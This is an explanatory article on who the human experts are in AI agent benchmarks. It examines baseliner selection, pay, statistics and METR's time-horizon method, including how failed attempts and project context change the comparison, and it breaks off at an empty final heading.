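# Who the human experts are in AI agent benchmarks

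## What a claim of matching human experts compares

An AI agent is an AI model that works through a task in many steps with tools such as a command line. For example, it writes code, runs it, reads the error message, and changes the code until it submits an answer or runs out of time. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) points out that the word has no widely accepted definition, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) defines agents more loosely as systems that can act in the world with limited human oversight. In practice, evaluators run a model plus a scaffold, the software that passes the model's commands to a computer and returns the results. Changing the scaffold can change the score even when the model stays the same.

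An agent benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for scoring each one. If an agent earns 60 points out of 100 for speeding up a training script, most readers can't tell whether that is good or bad. So evaluators sometimes give the same tasks to people and use their measured performance, called a human baseline, as a point of comparison. Each person recruited to attempt the tasks is a baseliner, and the group they come from is the reference population. *AppSci-Bench* (2026), a benchmark in which models build AI agents for a simulated business user, calls non-AI baselines rare in agent benchmarks.

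An agent matches a human baseline by matching its results, and it can do so using methods no person would use. *On Benchmarking Human-like Intelligence in Machines* (Ying, Collins et al., 2025) distinguishes "human-level" performance, which means matching the human score, from "human-like" performance, which also requires similar errors and uncertainty.

### Why evaluators compare agents with people

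Much of the interest in these comparisons comes from the prospect that AI could automate AI research. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) argues that this could speed up AI progress, bringing forward the benefits and also any destructive capabilities, and could leave fewer human researchers in a position to notice mistakes. The paper treats capability tests as leading indicators of automation, but warns that nobody knows how directly a benchmark result translates into faster research at a real company.

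*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) calls research automatable when AI can autonomously make technological improvements at least equivalent to those of human researchers, at an equal cost. Testing for that requires measuring what human researchers achieve and what they cost. It also requires deciding which human researchers to use for the comparison, and most of the problems start with that decision.

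### Five questions to put to a claim

Some claims are very broad. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* states that the leading systems now do at least as well as experts on standardised tests in various professions and sciences. That sentence summarises many tests with many different groups of people behind them, and a reader can't check it without going to the tests. Other claims are specific enough to take apart. Jaffe and Sherburn (2026), in *TasteVal*, report that the model Opus 5.5 exceeds their expert baseline at designing machine learning experiments and interpreting the results. For any claim of this type, five questions settle most of what it means:

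1. Who were the people, and how did the evaluators select them?
2. What did they know about the project beforehand?
3. What time, tools and pay did they have?
4. Which statistic of their results did the evaluators use?
5. On which tasks?

*STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for chemical and biological evaluations, calls for developers to disclose much of the same information, including the number of participants, their qualifications and how the evaluators recruited them.

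Jaffe and Sherburn selected experts by CV, recruiting 24 people who had research experience directly related to the tasks and had recently worked at organisations such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford. *Humans vs. Machines* (2026), which compares agents with people at reverse engineering (working out what a compiled program does without its source code), selects by results. Its reference group for each challenge is the ten highest-rated participants from an earlier study. Frontier agents trailed that group by 1.5 rubric points on one challenge and 0.43 on the other. Selecting people by their results on the challenge itself probably sets a higher bar than selecting by CV, because the group then includes anyone who happened to do well that day and leaves out strong engineers who did badly.

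At the other extreme, the humans may not be experts. *VISTA* (2026), a paper on visual reasoning in games and puzzles, takes its human references from four benchmarks. One used 486 members of the general public. Another used 106 participants from Prolific, an online recruitment platform. A third used 16 adults with at least a bachelor's degree, and the fourth used two computer science graduate students. "Human performance" is a fair label for all four groups, even though they are different populations.

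Experts with equal skill in a field can differ in context, which is prior knowledge of a particular project that is not in the task description. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a bug in a software package. The package's maintainer remembers similar bugs, knows where in the code to look, and knows whether the organisation would prefer a quick patch or a thorough fix. An equally skilled outside engineer knows none of this and is therefore a low-context worker.

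Jaffe and Sherburn paid their baseliners to spend 4 to 16 hours reading about the relevant field and writing a short literature review, guided only by a high-level summary of the upcoming problem. This raised their knowledge of the field but gave them little context, because the evaluators had created the tasks from scratch and nobody had worked on them before. Such a baseline is better evidence of how skilled newcomers perform on a problem than of how a team that has worked on it for a year would perform.

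The time budget, which is the working time a person or an agent is allowed for one attempt, can decide which of them does better. The review *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) reports that agents from 2024 and 2025 did better than human experts on AI research tasks with short time budgets and worse with long ones, so either result alone would describe only part of the data. The review found no later results for those tests.

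The tools people are allowed to use matter just as much, now that most programmers work with AI assistance. *AppSci-Bench* gave two people per task a soft four-hour limit and let them use Claude Code with Opus 4.8. The agent results also came from Opus 4.8, so the benchmark compares a model working alone with a person using the same model. That is a sensible thing to measure, but it doesn't compare AI with unaided humans. Jaffe and Sherburn instead barred their baseliners from using AI to design experiments or interpret results, and had a separate AI agent write and run the code for both people and models.

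Pay affects how hard people try and when they stop. Kwa and colleagues used baseliners who earned bonuses for finishing a task and for finishing it faster than others. Spending on the agent matters too. Jaffe and Sherburn gave people and models the same budgets of GPU time and calendar time, but an average Opus 5.5 run cost roughly a thirtieth as much as a baseliner's. Under Cunningham and colleagues' equal-cost definition, the model could have spent more, so its result may understate what it could do for the price of an expert.

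### One agent, five people, several verdicts

The choice of statistic is the easiest of the five to overlook. Suppose five experts each attempt a task once and score 20, 30, 40, 50 and 90 out of 100, while an agent scores 60 on the same task.

| Statistic | How it works | Human figure | Agent at 60 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median | The middle score | 40 | Ahead |
| Mean | The sum of the scores divided by five | 46 | Ahead |
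| Best of three | The highest of three independent attempts, averaged here over every possible choice of three | 73 | Behind |
| Top-decile cut-off | The score needed to be in the top tenth | 90 | Behind |

"The agent outperforms the average expert" and "the agent falls well short of the best experts" are both true here. Even comparisons with the mean and the median can give different results. An agent with a score of 43 would be above the median but below the mean, because one person's 90 raises the mean without changing the median.

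The best-of-three human score depends on which three of the five people are chosen. Of the ten possible groups, six include the person who scored 90, three have a top score of 50, and one has a top score of 40, which gives an average of 73. An evaluator who happened to recruit one of the four weaker groups would find the agent ahead. The expected human score also rises with the number of attempts, even though nobody's skill changes. It is 46 with one attempt, 62 for the best of two, 73 for the best of three, 82 for the best of four and 90 for the best of all five.

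The top-decile cut-off is ambiguous in a group of five, because a tenth of the group is less than one person. The table uses the best score as the cut-off. A common alternative interpolates between the two highest scores and gives 74. The agent falls short of both, but an agent scoring 80 would pass the interpolated cut-off and fail the other, so percentile claims are unreliable when the human baseline is this small.

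Jaffe and Sherburn used the best human attempt on each task but averaged the models' results over six runs per task. With 24 people and 8 tasks, the human figure is the best of about three attempts if each person took one task. This makes the comparison harder for the model, so the claim that Opus 5.5 exceeded the baseline is stronger than a claim that it exceeded the average expert. Comparing an agent's best run with a human average would favor the agent. *STREAM (ChemBio)* asks for a brief justification whenever the human figure is neither a mean nor the same measure as the model's.

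The headline result for Opus 5.5 is a compute multiplier of 2.3, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.15 to 4.37. This multiplier is the GPU time the expert baseline needs to reach a given score, divided by the GPU time the model needs to reach the same score. "Exceeds" therefore refers to efficiency here, and does not mean that the model's final scores were 2.3 times as high.

### Why completion times use the geometric mean

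Some benchmarks record how long people take instead of how well they score, and times behave differently from scores. One person may finish a task in an hour while another, also competent, needs nine. The arithmetic mean of the two is five hours, which is five times the quick time but more than half of the slow one. The geometric mean multiplies the times together and takes the root:

$$\left(t_1 \times t_2 \times \cdots \times t_n\right)^{1/n}$$

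The geometric mean of one hour and nine hours is $\sqrt{1 \times 9} = 3$ hours. This is three times the quick time and a third of the slow one, so it is the midpoint when times are compared by ratio. Averaging the logarithms of the two times and converting back gives the same answer.

Kwa and colleagues found that human completion times are roughly log-normally distributed, so ratios are the natural way to compare them. The logarithms of the times roughly follow a bell curve, and the times themselves have a long tail of very slow attempts. Kwa and colleagues also report that the geometric mean predicts AI models' performance better than the ordinary mean does. The geometric mean works poorly for scores because, unlike completion times, they can be zero, and a single zero makes the whole mean zero.

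### The tasks, and four benchmarks to know

An expert-level result applies to the tasks that both people and agents worked on, and performance varies a lot between types of task. Cunningham and colleagues found in recent system cards, the documents that developers publish about their models, that models generally beat people who had 8 to 40 hours to work on optimisation problems, where the aim is to raise or lower a number, but had low pass rates on complex debugging problems. Cunningham and colleagues add that these results are difficult to put on a common scale.

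Research without a ready-made score looks even harder for agents. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026) describes a trial in which frontier agents had six days and thousands of dollars of compute to work on the questions behind two unpublished conference papers. The agents completed all the engineering without human help but could not make substantial progress on the questions. Two papers is a tiny sample, but the result is a reason not to read "matches experts at machine learning engineering" as "matches experts at machine learning research". Jaffe and Sherburn say they designed their own tasks to be easy to verify and give quick feedback, and that this may overstate progress towards automating research judgement.

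Four sets of tasks recur in claims that compare agents with experts. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, has timed skilled people on software, machine learning and cybersecurity tasks of widely varying length. It uses those times to calculate a model's 50% time horizon, which is the time skilled people take on tasks that the model is predicted to have a 50% chance of completing.

RE-Bench consists of open-ended research engineering problems, such as making GPU code run faster. Specialists try to get the best score they can within a fixed time limit.

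*MLE-bench* (Chan, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2024) reuses finished competitions from Kaggle, a platform where people compete to build the most accurate predictive model. It ranks an agent's entry against the human leaderboard from the original competition.

*PaperBench* (Starace, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025) gives an agent a published machine learning paper and has it write code from scratch to reproduce the paper's results. On a subset of the papers, it compares agents with people who hold or are pursuing machine learning PhDs. *PaperBench* and *MLE-bench* both suggest using their scores to measure autonomy under the safety frameworks of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, which describe how those companies plan to manage the risks of more capable models.

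Each comparison uses a different statistic for human performance. METR uses the geometric mean of human completion times, and when it converts RE-Bench scores into passes and failures, it sets the threshold at the average human score. A Kaggle medal depends on leaderboard rank, and PaperBench uses the best of three human attempts. The hypothetical agent with 60 points would beat the average, usually lose to the best of three, and win a medal only if medals went far enough down the leaderboard.

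## Reading a METR time horizon, based on contractors who finished the task

In January 2026, METR (2026) put the 50% time horizon of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 at 320 minutes of human working time. Agents typically finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people, according to METR's web page of current figures, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. Because the horizon is measured in human time, it depends on which people METR timed and how it used their results. For most tasks, METR paid contractors to make attempts and kept only the times of those who succeeded.

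### The contractors and their working conditions

Kwa and colleagues describe the contractors as skilled professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. They averaged about five years of relevant experience, and the software engineers had more than the others. Most had attended one of the world's top 100 universities. When METR defines a horizon in terms of "human expert" time, it mostly means this group.

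Kwa and colleagues think their baseliners are probably much more skilled than the average software engineer, so METR's human times would be shorter than an average engineer's. But one of the paper's main authors at METR writes in a January 2026 note on the method's limits that top engineers, such as employees of AI labs, would be faster than the baseliners. A model's horizon would therefore be shorter if METR had timed lab employees, and probably longer if it had timed average engineers.

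Most of the contractors' attempts were on tasks from HCAST, a collection covering software, machine learning, cybersecurity and general reasoning. The original time-horizon suite used 97 of these tasks, which take people between a minute and 30 hours. In one that takes about an hour, the contractor writes a Python script to convert data files from one format to another, inferring the rules from examples. Each HCAST task has a success threshold, which the contractor tries to reach as quickly as possible.

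Baseliners worked in the same computer environment as the agents. METR banned AI tools on these tasks, recorded baseliners' screens and audio to prevent cheating, and excluded attempts that broke the rules.

In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin quotes the pay rates from the HCAST paper. Baseliners earned $50 to $100 an hour, plus performance bonuses worth $25 to $150 an hour. The bonus for success was half the person's hourly rate multiplied by the average time all baseliners spent on the task. The bonus for being the fastest was the full hourly rate multiplied by the same average. On a task that took three hours on average, someone on $80 an hour would get $120 for succeeding and another $240 for being the fastest.

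HCAST supplies only some of the human times in the original suite:

| Task set | Length for people | Source of the human times | Successful attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWAA, 66 tasks | 1 to 30 seconds | METR employees | 236 of 249 |
| HCAST, 97 tasks | 1 minute to 30 hours | Contractors, with researcher estimates for 21 tasks | 286 of about 460 |
| RE-Bench, 7 tasks | Fixed at 8 hours | Contractors from the same pool, with AI tools allowed | No success threshold for people |

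SWAA (software atomic actions) consists of single-step questions, such as which of four files is most likely to contain a password. METR timed its own employees on these questions. It built a web app that stops the clock when the person picks an answer, because its usual setup adds seconds or even tens of seconds to each attempt. Using employees makes little difference to recent time horizons, since models from GPT-4 onwards answer almost all of these questions correctly.

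The attempt counts are less clear than the table suggests. Kwa and colleagues report 286 successes out of 558 attempts (51%) on HCAST and RE-Bench together in the main text, but 286 out of approximately 460 (about 62%) on HCAST alone in an appendix. Either way, METR discarded a large share of the attempts. Anyone quoting a baseliner success rate should say which total they used.

Researchers estimated the human time for the 21 HCAST tasks without a usable baseline. They used the times for similar tasks and for test runs in which someone completed the task to check that it worked, without following the strict baseline conditions.

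### From attempts to a horizon

Suppose five contractors attempt a debugging task. Three reach the success threshold, after one, two and four hours. One gives up after three hours and another after six. METR drops the two failures and takes the geometric mean of the successful times:

$$\left(1 \times 2 \times 4\right)^{1/3} = 2 \text{ hours}$$

Two hours becomes the task's length, and METR repeats the calculation for every task that has successful baselines.

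The agent then attempts each task several times. Kwa and colleagues used about eight runs per task, and METR now uses six. Each run counts as a success or a failure. METR fits a logistic curve to the results, which predicts the agent's chance of success from the length of the task:

$$p_{\text{success}} = \sigma\big((\log h - \log t)\cdot\beta\big), \qquad \sigma(x)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}$$

Here $t$ is the task's length in human time, $h$ is the agent's 50% time horizon, and the slope $\beta$ controls how quickly success falls off as tasks get longer. The function $\sigma$ converts any number into a probability. Fitting finds the $h$ and $\beta$ that best match the agent's record of successes and failures, giving less weight to tasks from large families of similar tasks. When $t$ equals $h$, the logarithms cancel and $\sigma(0)=0.5$, so $h$ is the length at which the curve passes through 50%.

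With natural logarithms, the same formula has a simpler form in terms of odds:

$$\frac{p}{1-p} = \left(\frac{h}{t}\right)^{\beta}$$

For an invented agent with a 50% time horizon of one hour and a slope of 1, the curve predicts a success rate of 80% on 15-minute tasks, 50% on one-hour tasks, 33% on the two-hour debugging task and 20% on four-hour tasks. Its 80% time horizon is therefore 15 minutes, a quarter of its 50% horizon. Kwa and colleagues found a similar gap in real models, whose 80% horizons were four to six times shorter than their 50% horizons.

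Epoch AI, a research institute, extrapolated the curve further and found that a model with a one-hour horizon would reach 99% success only on tasks shorter than a minute. METR warned in its January note that nobody can fit horizons at 99% reliability without much larger and better benchmarks, so this estimate is only a rough illustration.

The 50% success rate at the horizon is an average across tasks of that length, and an agent's success rate on individual tasks can be much higher or lower. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, METR found that a GPT-5 agent succeeded every time on about a third of the tasks, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. A company therefore can't estimate an agent's chance of success on a particular two-hour task from the horizon alone.

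The odds formula depends only on the ratio of $h$ to $t$, so if METR doubled every human time, the fitted horizon would double too, with no change in what the agent did. If METR's contractors were consistently twice as slow as the engineers a reader has in mind, the horizon relative to those engineers would be half the published one.

The curve assumes that difficulty for an AI model rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) relaxed this assumption using data on 228 tasks and 26 AI systems. Difficulty barely rose between 2-minute and 30-minute tasks, but outside that range it rose almost as METR assumes. Moving from a 3-minute to a 30-minute horizon is therefore much easier than moving from 30 minutes to 5 hours, even though both are tenfold increases.

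Part of the reason may be that people spend much of a short task on things other than the work itself. Kwa and colleagues watched recordings of 50 baselines and found that on tasks of 5 to 15 minutes, people spent 25% to 75% of the time reading instructions or working out how to submit an answer, so a ten-minute task might contain less than three minutes of work.

### What dropping the failures does

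Kwa and colleagues dropped failures partly because including them would have required far more attempts, to work out how people's chance of success on each task rises with time. They also wanted to exclude failures with causes that don't apply to AI models. Many baseliners seemed to fail because they lacked the right expertise, got bored or had to stop for some other reason.

Excluding people who quit makes hard tasks look shorter than they are. In the invented debugging task, one person quit after six hours without solving it, which is evidence that the task is long, but METR's two-hour rating doesn't reflect this. Treating both quitting times as finishing times would raise the geometric mean to 2.7 hours, which is still too low because both people would have needed longer to finish.

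Survival analysis, the standard statistical method for this kind of data, treats a failed six-hour attempt as evidence that the task takes that person more than six hours. METR acknowledges in its January note that survival analysis would increase the measured task lengths. Longer tasks mean longer horizons, so dropping the failures makes models look less capable. Kwa and colleagues expect the bias to be largest on long tasks, where often fewer than half of the baseliners succeeded, and say they may therefore be underestimating the pace of improvement.

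*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a reanalysis on the forum LessWrong, found that accounting for failed attempts raises horizons by 28% to 47%. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) made a related adjustment, changing estimated task lengths to account for the human success rate where it was available. Horizons from that study and the original paper can therefore rest on different definitions of task length.

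The right adjustment depends on why people failed, so the higher figure is not necessarily the correct one. If the person who quit after six hours was a security specialist attempting a machine learning task, the failure is weak evidence about how long a machine learning engineer would need. If the person quit because the task was hard, METR should count the failure. Kwa and colleagues try to match people with suitable tasks, but admit that the matching is unlikely to be perfect.

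### Why the baseliners' own horizon is only 1.5 hours

The same method can produce a time horizon for people if their failures are counted. Kwa and colleagues tried this with their baseliners and got about 1.5 hours. On a natural reading of the term, the horizon should have been about eight hours, because METR paid people for up to eight hours per task. Epoch AI points out that the baseliners succeeded on nearly all of the four-second tasks but only about half of the one-hour tasks.

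Kwa and colleagues write in an appendix that if the true human level were 1.5 hours, the best models would surpass humans within seven months. Elsewhere in the paper, they report a horizon of around 110 minutes for OpenAI's o3, so models would already have passed that level in 2025.

Kwa and colleagues call the 1.5 hours artificially low and blame their payment scheme. Contractors earned their hourly rate on whatever they worked on, but they got bonuses only for success. A contractor who was two hours into a hard task and doubted they would solve it could raise their expected pay by submitting a quick guess or giving up, then starting an easier task. This suited METR, which wanted as many successful baselines as possible, but it makes the failure rate a poor measure of what people can do. In the attempts the researchers reviewed, people sometimes gave up on tasks that seemed within their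 abilities.

This is a good reason to think the true figure is above 1.5 hours, though we can't tell from it how far above. AI agents sometimes give up too. Kwa and colleagues categorised 32 failed runs by o1, an earlier OpenAI model, and attributed 16 to the agent abandoning the task prematurely. They count these failures against the model but leave the equivalent human failures out of the task lengths.

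The forum post *Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?* argues for using the human failures despite their flaws. METR holds every model to a 50% success rate at all task lengths, but its own baseliners fall well below that rate on long tasks. The post instead plots one logistic curve of success rate against task length for the model and another for the baseliners, and defines the model's horizon as the task length where the curves cross. Below that length, the model succeeds more often than the baseliners did.

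For GPT-5, the curves cross at 269 minutes. In the same data, its ordinary 50% horizon is 137 minutes and the baseliners' is 98 minutes. By the post's measure, horizons doubled every 1.9 months instead of roughly every seven months, and models would match the baseliners at every task length in about 2026 or 2027.

The result for Claude Opus 4.5 shows the weakness of this approach. Its curve is almost parallel to the human one, so the two cross only at 444 billion minutes, or more than 800,000 years. The post warns against taking that number literally and estimates how it would change if the people were better motivated. The human curve predicts that baseliners succeed on 22% of 16-hour tasks. If they succeeded on 50%, the crossing point would fall to 35.9 minutes. Whether the model is more reliable than people on any task they might realistically attempt, or only on tasks shorter than about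 36 minutes, therefore depends on how often well-motivated people would succeed at long tasks, which nobody has measured well.

METR's standard horizon avoids that instability because it uses only the times of people who succeeded, but for the same reason it can't show whether a model is more reliable than people. METR's baseliners fell short of the near-perfect success rate on two-hour tasks that readers might expect of human experts. The post is probably right that a fair comparison needs human reliability data, but METR's existing data probably isn't good enough, as METR itself says. Collecting new baselines from people with a strong incentive to keep going would address both problems.

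### Criticism of recruitment and pay

Witkin's main objection is that a few people from one social network can't represent software engineers in general, let alone humans. He quotes the HCAST paper, according to which METR recruited its baseliners "primarily" through its employees' professional network. The 140 baseliners made 563 attempts, or about four each. From the 286 successes and 97 tasks in the time-horizon suite, Witkin estimates about three baselines per task, with probably fewer on the hard ones. Excluding the 21 tasks with estimated times raises the average to nearly four.

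The small number of people per task matters less than it seems, because a horizon comes from fitting a curve to more than a hundred tasks, and errors from tasks rated too long and too short partly cancel out. Witkin correctly points out that METR's confidence intervals treat the human times as exact. When ErnestScribbler included the uncertainty in those times, the intervals around the horizons widened by 14%. This is worth correcting, but it changes little because METR's intervals are already so wide. For example, the January figure for Opus 4.5 had a 95% confidence interval of 170 to 729 minutes.

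Recruiting from one network is a more serious problem, because errors in the same direction don't cancel. ErnestScribbler found that a systematic error as large as the typical difference between baseliners would move horizons by a factor of 2.3 either way. For a horizon of 320 minutes, that means a range from about 2.3 hours to more than 12 hours. Nobody has shown that METR's acquaintances differ from other engineers by that much, but so few people took part that a difference of that size is hard to rule out.

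Witkin also argues that METR's hourly pay gave people a reason to work slowly, and that the speed bonus did little to change this because only the fastest person received it. This argument is strongest if a baseliner had no other tasks to move on to. If other tasks were available, someone who finished early could start the next one at the same hourly rate and have another chance at a bonus. Kwa and colleagues describe contractors leaving tasks early to try for a bonus on another task. Hourly pay may still have made some people less hurried, but METR's account suggests that the scheme also made people quit too soon. It could therefore have both inflated the times of those who finished and lowered the success rate.

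Witkin has better evidence that the times are longer than professionals would take in real work. In the recordings, baseliners spent over a quarter of their time reminding themselves of information, such as how to set up a particular kind of network connection. METR's engineers also fixed issues in a familiar codebase 5 to 18 times faster than contractors did. METR itself says on its current web page that its figures probably overestimate how long an expert would take, because the baseliners have less context than people doing similar work in their own jobs.

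METR usually defends its horizons by arguing that the trend matters more than any single one. If every human time is too long by the same factor, every model's horizon is too long by that factor too, but the doubling time is unchanged. Kwa and colleagues argue that their forecast would hold even with a tenfold error. They also repeated parts of their analysis using only baseliners whose abilities they were confident in, only the fastest time on each task, or only the slowest, and found that the results were largely robust.

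Witkin replies that the error may differ between short and long tasks. Specialists can't do a one-minute task much faster than anyone else, but they might cut a ten-hour task to two hours. If so, METR overestimates how long its long tasks take specialists, and progress has been slower than METR's graph shows.

ErnestScribbler's results support METR's doubling time, which changed by less than 10% in every variation tested. ErnestScribbler has not yet tested whether METR tended to give harder tasks to stronger people, but has asked METR for the data needed to check. If METR did, its long tasks would look too short compared with its short ones, and the doubling time could change.

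A robust trend does little, however, to support a claim that a model matches human experts. "This model can do tasks that take experts five hours" is a claim about the level of the horizon, which these errors do affect. The choice of average also matters. METR estimates in its January note that using the arithmetic mean would raise average task times by about 25%.

### Long tasks without measured human times

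As models improve, their horizons depend increasingly on tasks that METR has not timed anyone doing. According to METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026), most of the tasks behind the original horizons took contractors eight hours or less. In January 2026, METR released Time Horizon 1.1, which expanded the suite from 170 tasks to 228 and increased the number of tasks lasting eight hours or more from 14 to 31. METR had measured human times for 6 of the original 14 but has them for only 5 of the 31. The times for the other 26 are estimates.

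Adding more long tasks narrows the confidence interval for a strong model's time horizon. For Opus 4.5, the upper end fell from 4.4 times the central estimate to 2.3 times. But the interval assumes that the task lengths are right. If METR's researchers tend to overestimate how long people need for a difficult project, adding more tasks with estimated times will not reveal the mistake. According to the January note, Tom Cunningham of METR is concerned that systematic errors on long tasks could lead METR to misjudge how much progress accelerated in 2025.

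Time Horizon 1.1 also shows how much the same model's horizon can change. METR revised the human time estimates of 26 existing tasks, changed other task definitions and moved to new testing software. GPT-5's horizon rose from 138 minutes to 214, while the horizons of two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%. METR attributes the changes mainly to the new selection of tasks and to random variation between runs. Two equally capable models could therefore have different horizons if one was measured on the old suite and the other on the new one.

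In March, METR (2026) reported that fixing a mistake in regularisation, a technique that stops a fitted curve from following noise too closely, had lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20%. The January figures, including the 320 minutes for Opus 4.5, predate that fix. METR added that as models approached the limit of what its tasks could measure, its results were becoming more sensitive to such modelling choices. In May, it warned on its web page that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with the current task suite.

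METR's latest results, dated 20 November 2026, are in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises coverage by MIT Technology Review, reports that the update adds more open-ended tasks and tasks estimated to take humans much longer. Some of the new tests depend on human judgement. In one, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR researchers scored the designs and found none useful. In another, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

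Results like these compare the quality of work, so a reader needs to know who the human judges were as well as who did the task. For the longer tasks, the figure to look for is still how many of those tasks METR has timed people completing. The appendix on difficulty estimation and baselining in Kinniment and colleagues' paper is the place to start.

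## How prior knowledge of a project changes the human time

METR's contractors usually saw a task's code for the first time when the clock started. People who already work on a project can be much faster, and METR measured the difference on one of its own code repositories. Contractors took roughly 5 to 18 times as long as METR's staff to fix the same issues, though that range comes from only four comparisons.

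### The experiment on METR's own repository

Kwa and colleagues took five recent issues from an internal repository. An issue is a written bug report or request for a change. METR's staff had to resolve these five anyway as part of their jobs. The issues were also uncontaminated, meaning models could not have learned the solutions in training. One issue contained two unrelated pieces of work, so the researchers split it, making six tasks in total.

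The researchers recorded how long the staff who maintain the repository took on each task. They also had outside contractors attempt some of the tasks, and ran agents based on three 2024 models: GPT-4o, the newer version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and o1.

Software scores most of METR's tasks, but here maintainers graded the solutions by hand, as if they were reviewing pull requests, which are proposed code changes that someone checks before merging them into the project. A solution scored 1 if it was ready to merge, 0.75 if it had trivial flaws but was good enough to merge, 0.25 if it needed minor changes first, and 0 if it needed fundamental rework.

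| Task | Maintainer's time | Contractor's time | Contractor's score | Ratio of times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Issue 1 | 5 minutes | 81 minutes | 1 | 16.2 |
| Issue 8 | 20 minutes | 113 minutes | 0.25 | 5.7 |
| Issue 9, second part | 5 minutes | 69 minutes | 1, on a slight variant | 13.8 |
| Issue 11 | 5 minutes | 93 minutes | 0.75 | 18.6 |
| Issue 9, first part | 235 minutes | None reported | | |
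| Issue 10 | 20 minutes | None reported | | |

The last column shows each contractor's time divided by the maintainer's time. Its lowest and highest values, rounded down, give the published range of 5 to 18.

The low end of the range, 5.7, is less reliable than the high end. It comes from Issue 8, where the contractor spent 113 minutes and scored only 0.25, which means a maintainer would not have merged the work. METR would normally have excluded this attempt. Finishing the job would have taken longer, so 5.7 is a minimum for that issue. Without Issue 8, the range is 14 to 19, but it is based on three pairs, one of which compares slightly different tasks.

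Small timing errors also matter when the maintainer's time is so short. If the maintainer who fixed Issue 1 really took eight minutes instead of five, the ratio would fall from 16 to 10.

The text of Issue 8 is little more than a note that the hierarchical bootstrapping does not currently reweight runs. Bootstrapping estimates uncertainty by repeatedly resampling the data. A maintainer already knows which part of the code does this, what the weights are for and what the output should look like after the fix, but a contractor has to work all of that out before changing anything.

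Context also helped people judge the work. When different maintainers graded the same solutions, their scores had a correlation of 88% to 91%. Contractors' scores had a correlation of 50% to 60%. Contractors also took an average of 8 minutes per solution, compared with 3.5 for maintainers.

### Agents did about as well as the contractor times predicted

Kwa and colleagues report that the agents' results were reasonably consistent with contractors' times but not with maintainers'. This can be checked roughly against the published numbers. On METR's main tasks, the 50% time horizon was about 9 minutes for GPT-4o, 29 minutes for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 39 minutes for o1. A model should succeed more than half the time only on issues shorter than its horizon.

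Four issues have both a maintainer's time and a contractor's time, which gives twelve combinations of issue and model. We would expect the models to score above 50% in eleven of these combinations based on the maintainers' times, and in none based on the contractors' times. Their average score was above 50% in three. Predictions from the maintainers' times were therefore correct in four of the twelve combinations, and predictions from the contractors' times were correct in nine.

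This check is crude, because average scores include partial credit and the combinations are not independent. The contractors' times also failed to predict some real successes. For example, o1 averaged 0.875 on Issue 1, which took a contractor 81 minutes. The paper claims only that the agents' results are "not inconsistent" with contractor times, and four issues could not support a much stronger claim.

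Issue 11 is the clearest case of a maintainer's time being a poor guide to whether agents can do a task. It required adding simple comments to ten Python files, which took a maintainer less than five minutes, but the agents never completed it in about 30 runs.

Agents and contractors struggled for different reasons, though. Contractors often didn't know the tools and techniques the project used. They asked what DVC was (a tool for managing data and the steps that process it) or needed reminding what bootstrapping meant. The agents had this knowledge but had trouble with the larger context of a real codebase.

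So the match between agents and contractors may not carry over to other projects. A repository full of obscure but well-documented tools would probably slow contractors more than agents, while one with familiar tools and many unwritten conventions might slow agents more.

### Converting a one-hour horizon

Suppose the ratios from the repository held for every task. A model with a one-hour horizon measured against contractors would then have a horizon of only about 3 to 11 minutes measured against maintainers:

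$$\frac{60}{18.6} \approx 3.2 \qquad\qquad \frac{60}{5.65} \approx 10.6$$

*Interpreting the METR Time Horizons Post*, a LessWrong essay, does the same calculation for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and converts a 50-minute horizon into 3 to 10 minutes for someone who knows the codebase.

This is a useful warning against reading "one hour" as an hour of a maintainer's normal work. But it is a bad conversion formula, mainly because METR built its benchmark tasks to need little context, while the repository issues were ordinary work. A self-contained puzzle has no maintainer who has spent years with it. On METR's own tasks, baseliners spent about a quarter of their time reminding themselves of information. Cutting that out would make them only about 1.3 times as fast, far less than 5 times.

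The ratio probably also shrinks as tasks get longer. A respondent to the LessWrong essay argues that the large ratios arise because the informed person brings months of context to a very short job. The respondent guesses that a project taking an informed person a month would take a newcomer two months, or perhaps six in a difficult field, but not 5 to 18 months. The essay's author agreed that the gap should narrow on longer tasks, but still thought readers should heavily discount horizons of around an hour.

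METR's four pairs can't test this, because the maintainer needed at most 20 minutes in each, and the one long issue, at 235 minutes, has no contractor time. The pairs are, however, compatible with contractors needing a fixed amount of extra time to learn the project. Contractors took 76, 93, 64 and 88 minutes longer than maintainers, an average of about 80. If a newcomer always needed 80 extra minutes, they would take 17 times as long as a maintainer on a fix that takes the maintainer five minutes, 5 times as long on a 20-minute fix and 1.3 times as long on the 235-minute issue.

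The time needed to learn a project isn't completely fixed, since larger changes usually require learning more of it. Subtracting a fixed 80 minutes would also give a negative time for contractor tasks shorter than that. But the choice between a ratio and a fixed time makes a large difference for recent models. Dividing the 320-minute horizon of Claude Opus 4.5 by the ratios in the table gives 17 to 57 minutes, while subtracting 80 minutes gives four hours, though neither result is a measurement of what Opus 4.5 can do.

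The choice between contractors and maintainers also affects the trend. If maintainers need 80 fewer minutes per task, a model's horizon that doubles from 160 to 320 minutes of contractor time triples from 80 to 240 minutes of maintainer time. Progress relative to maintainers could therefore be faster than METR's graph shows, even though the horizon is shorter.

### More skill, less context

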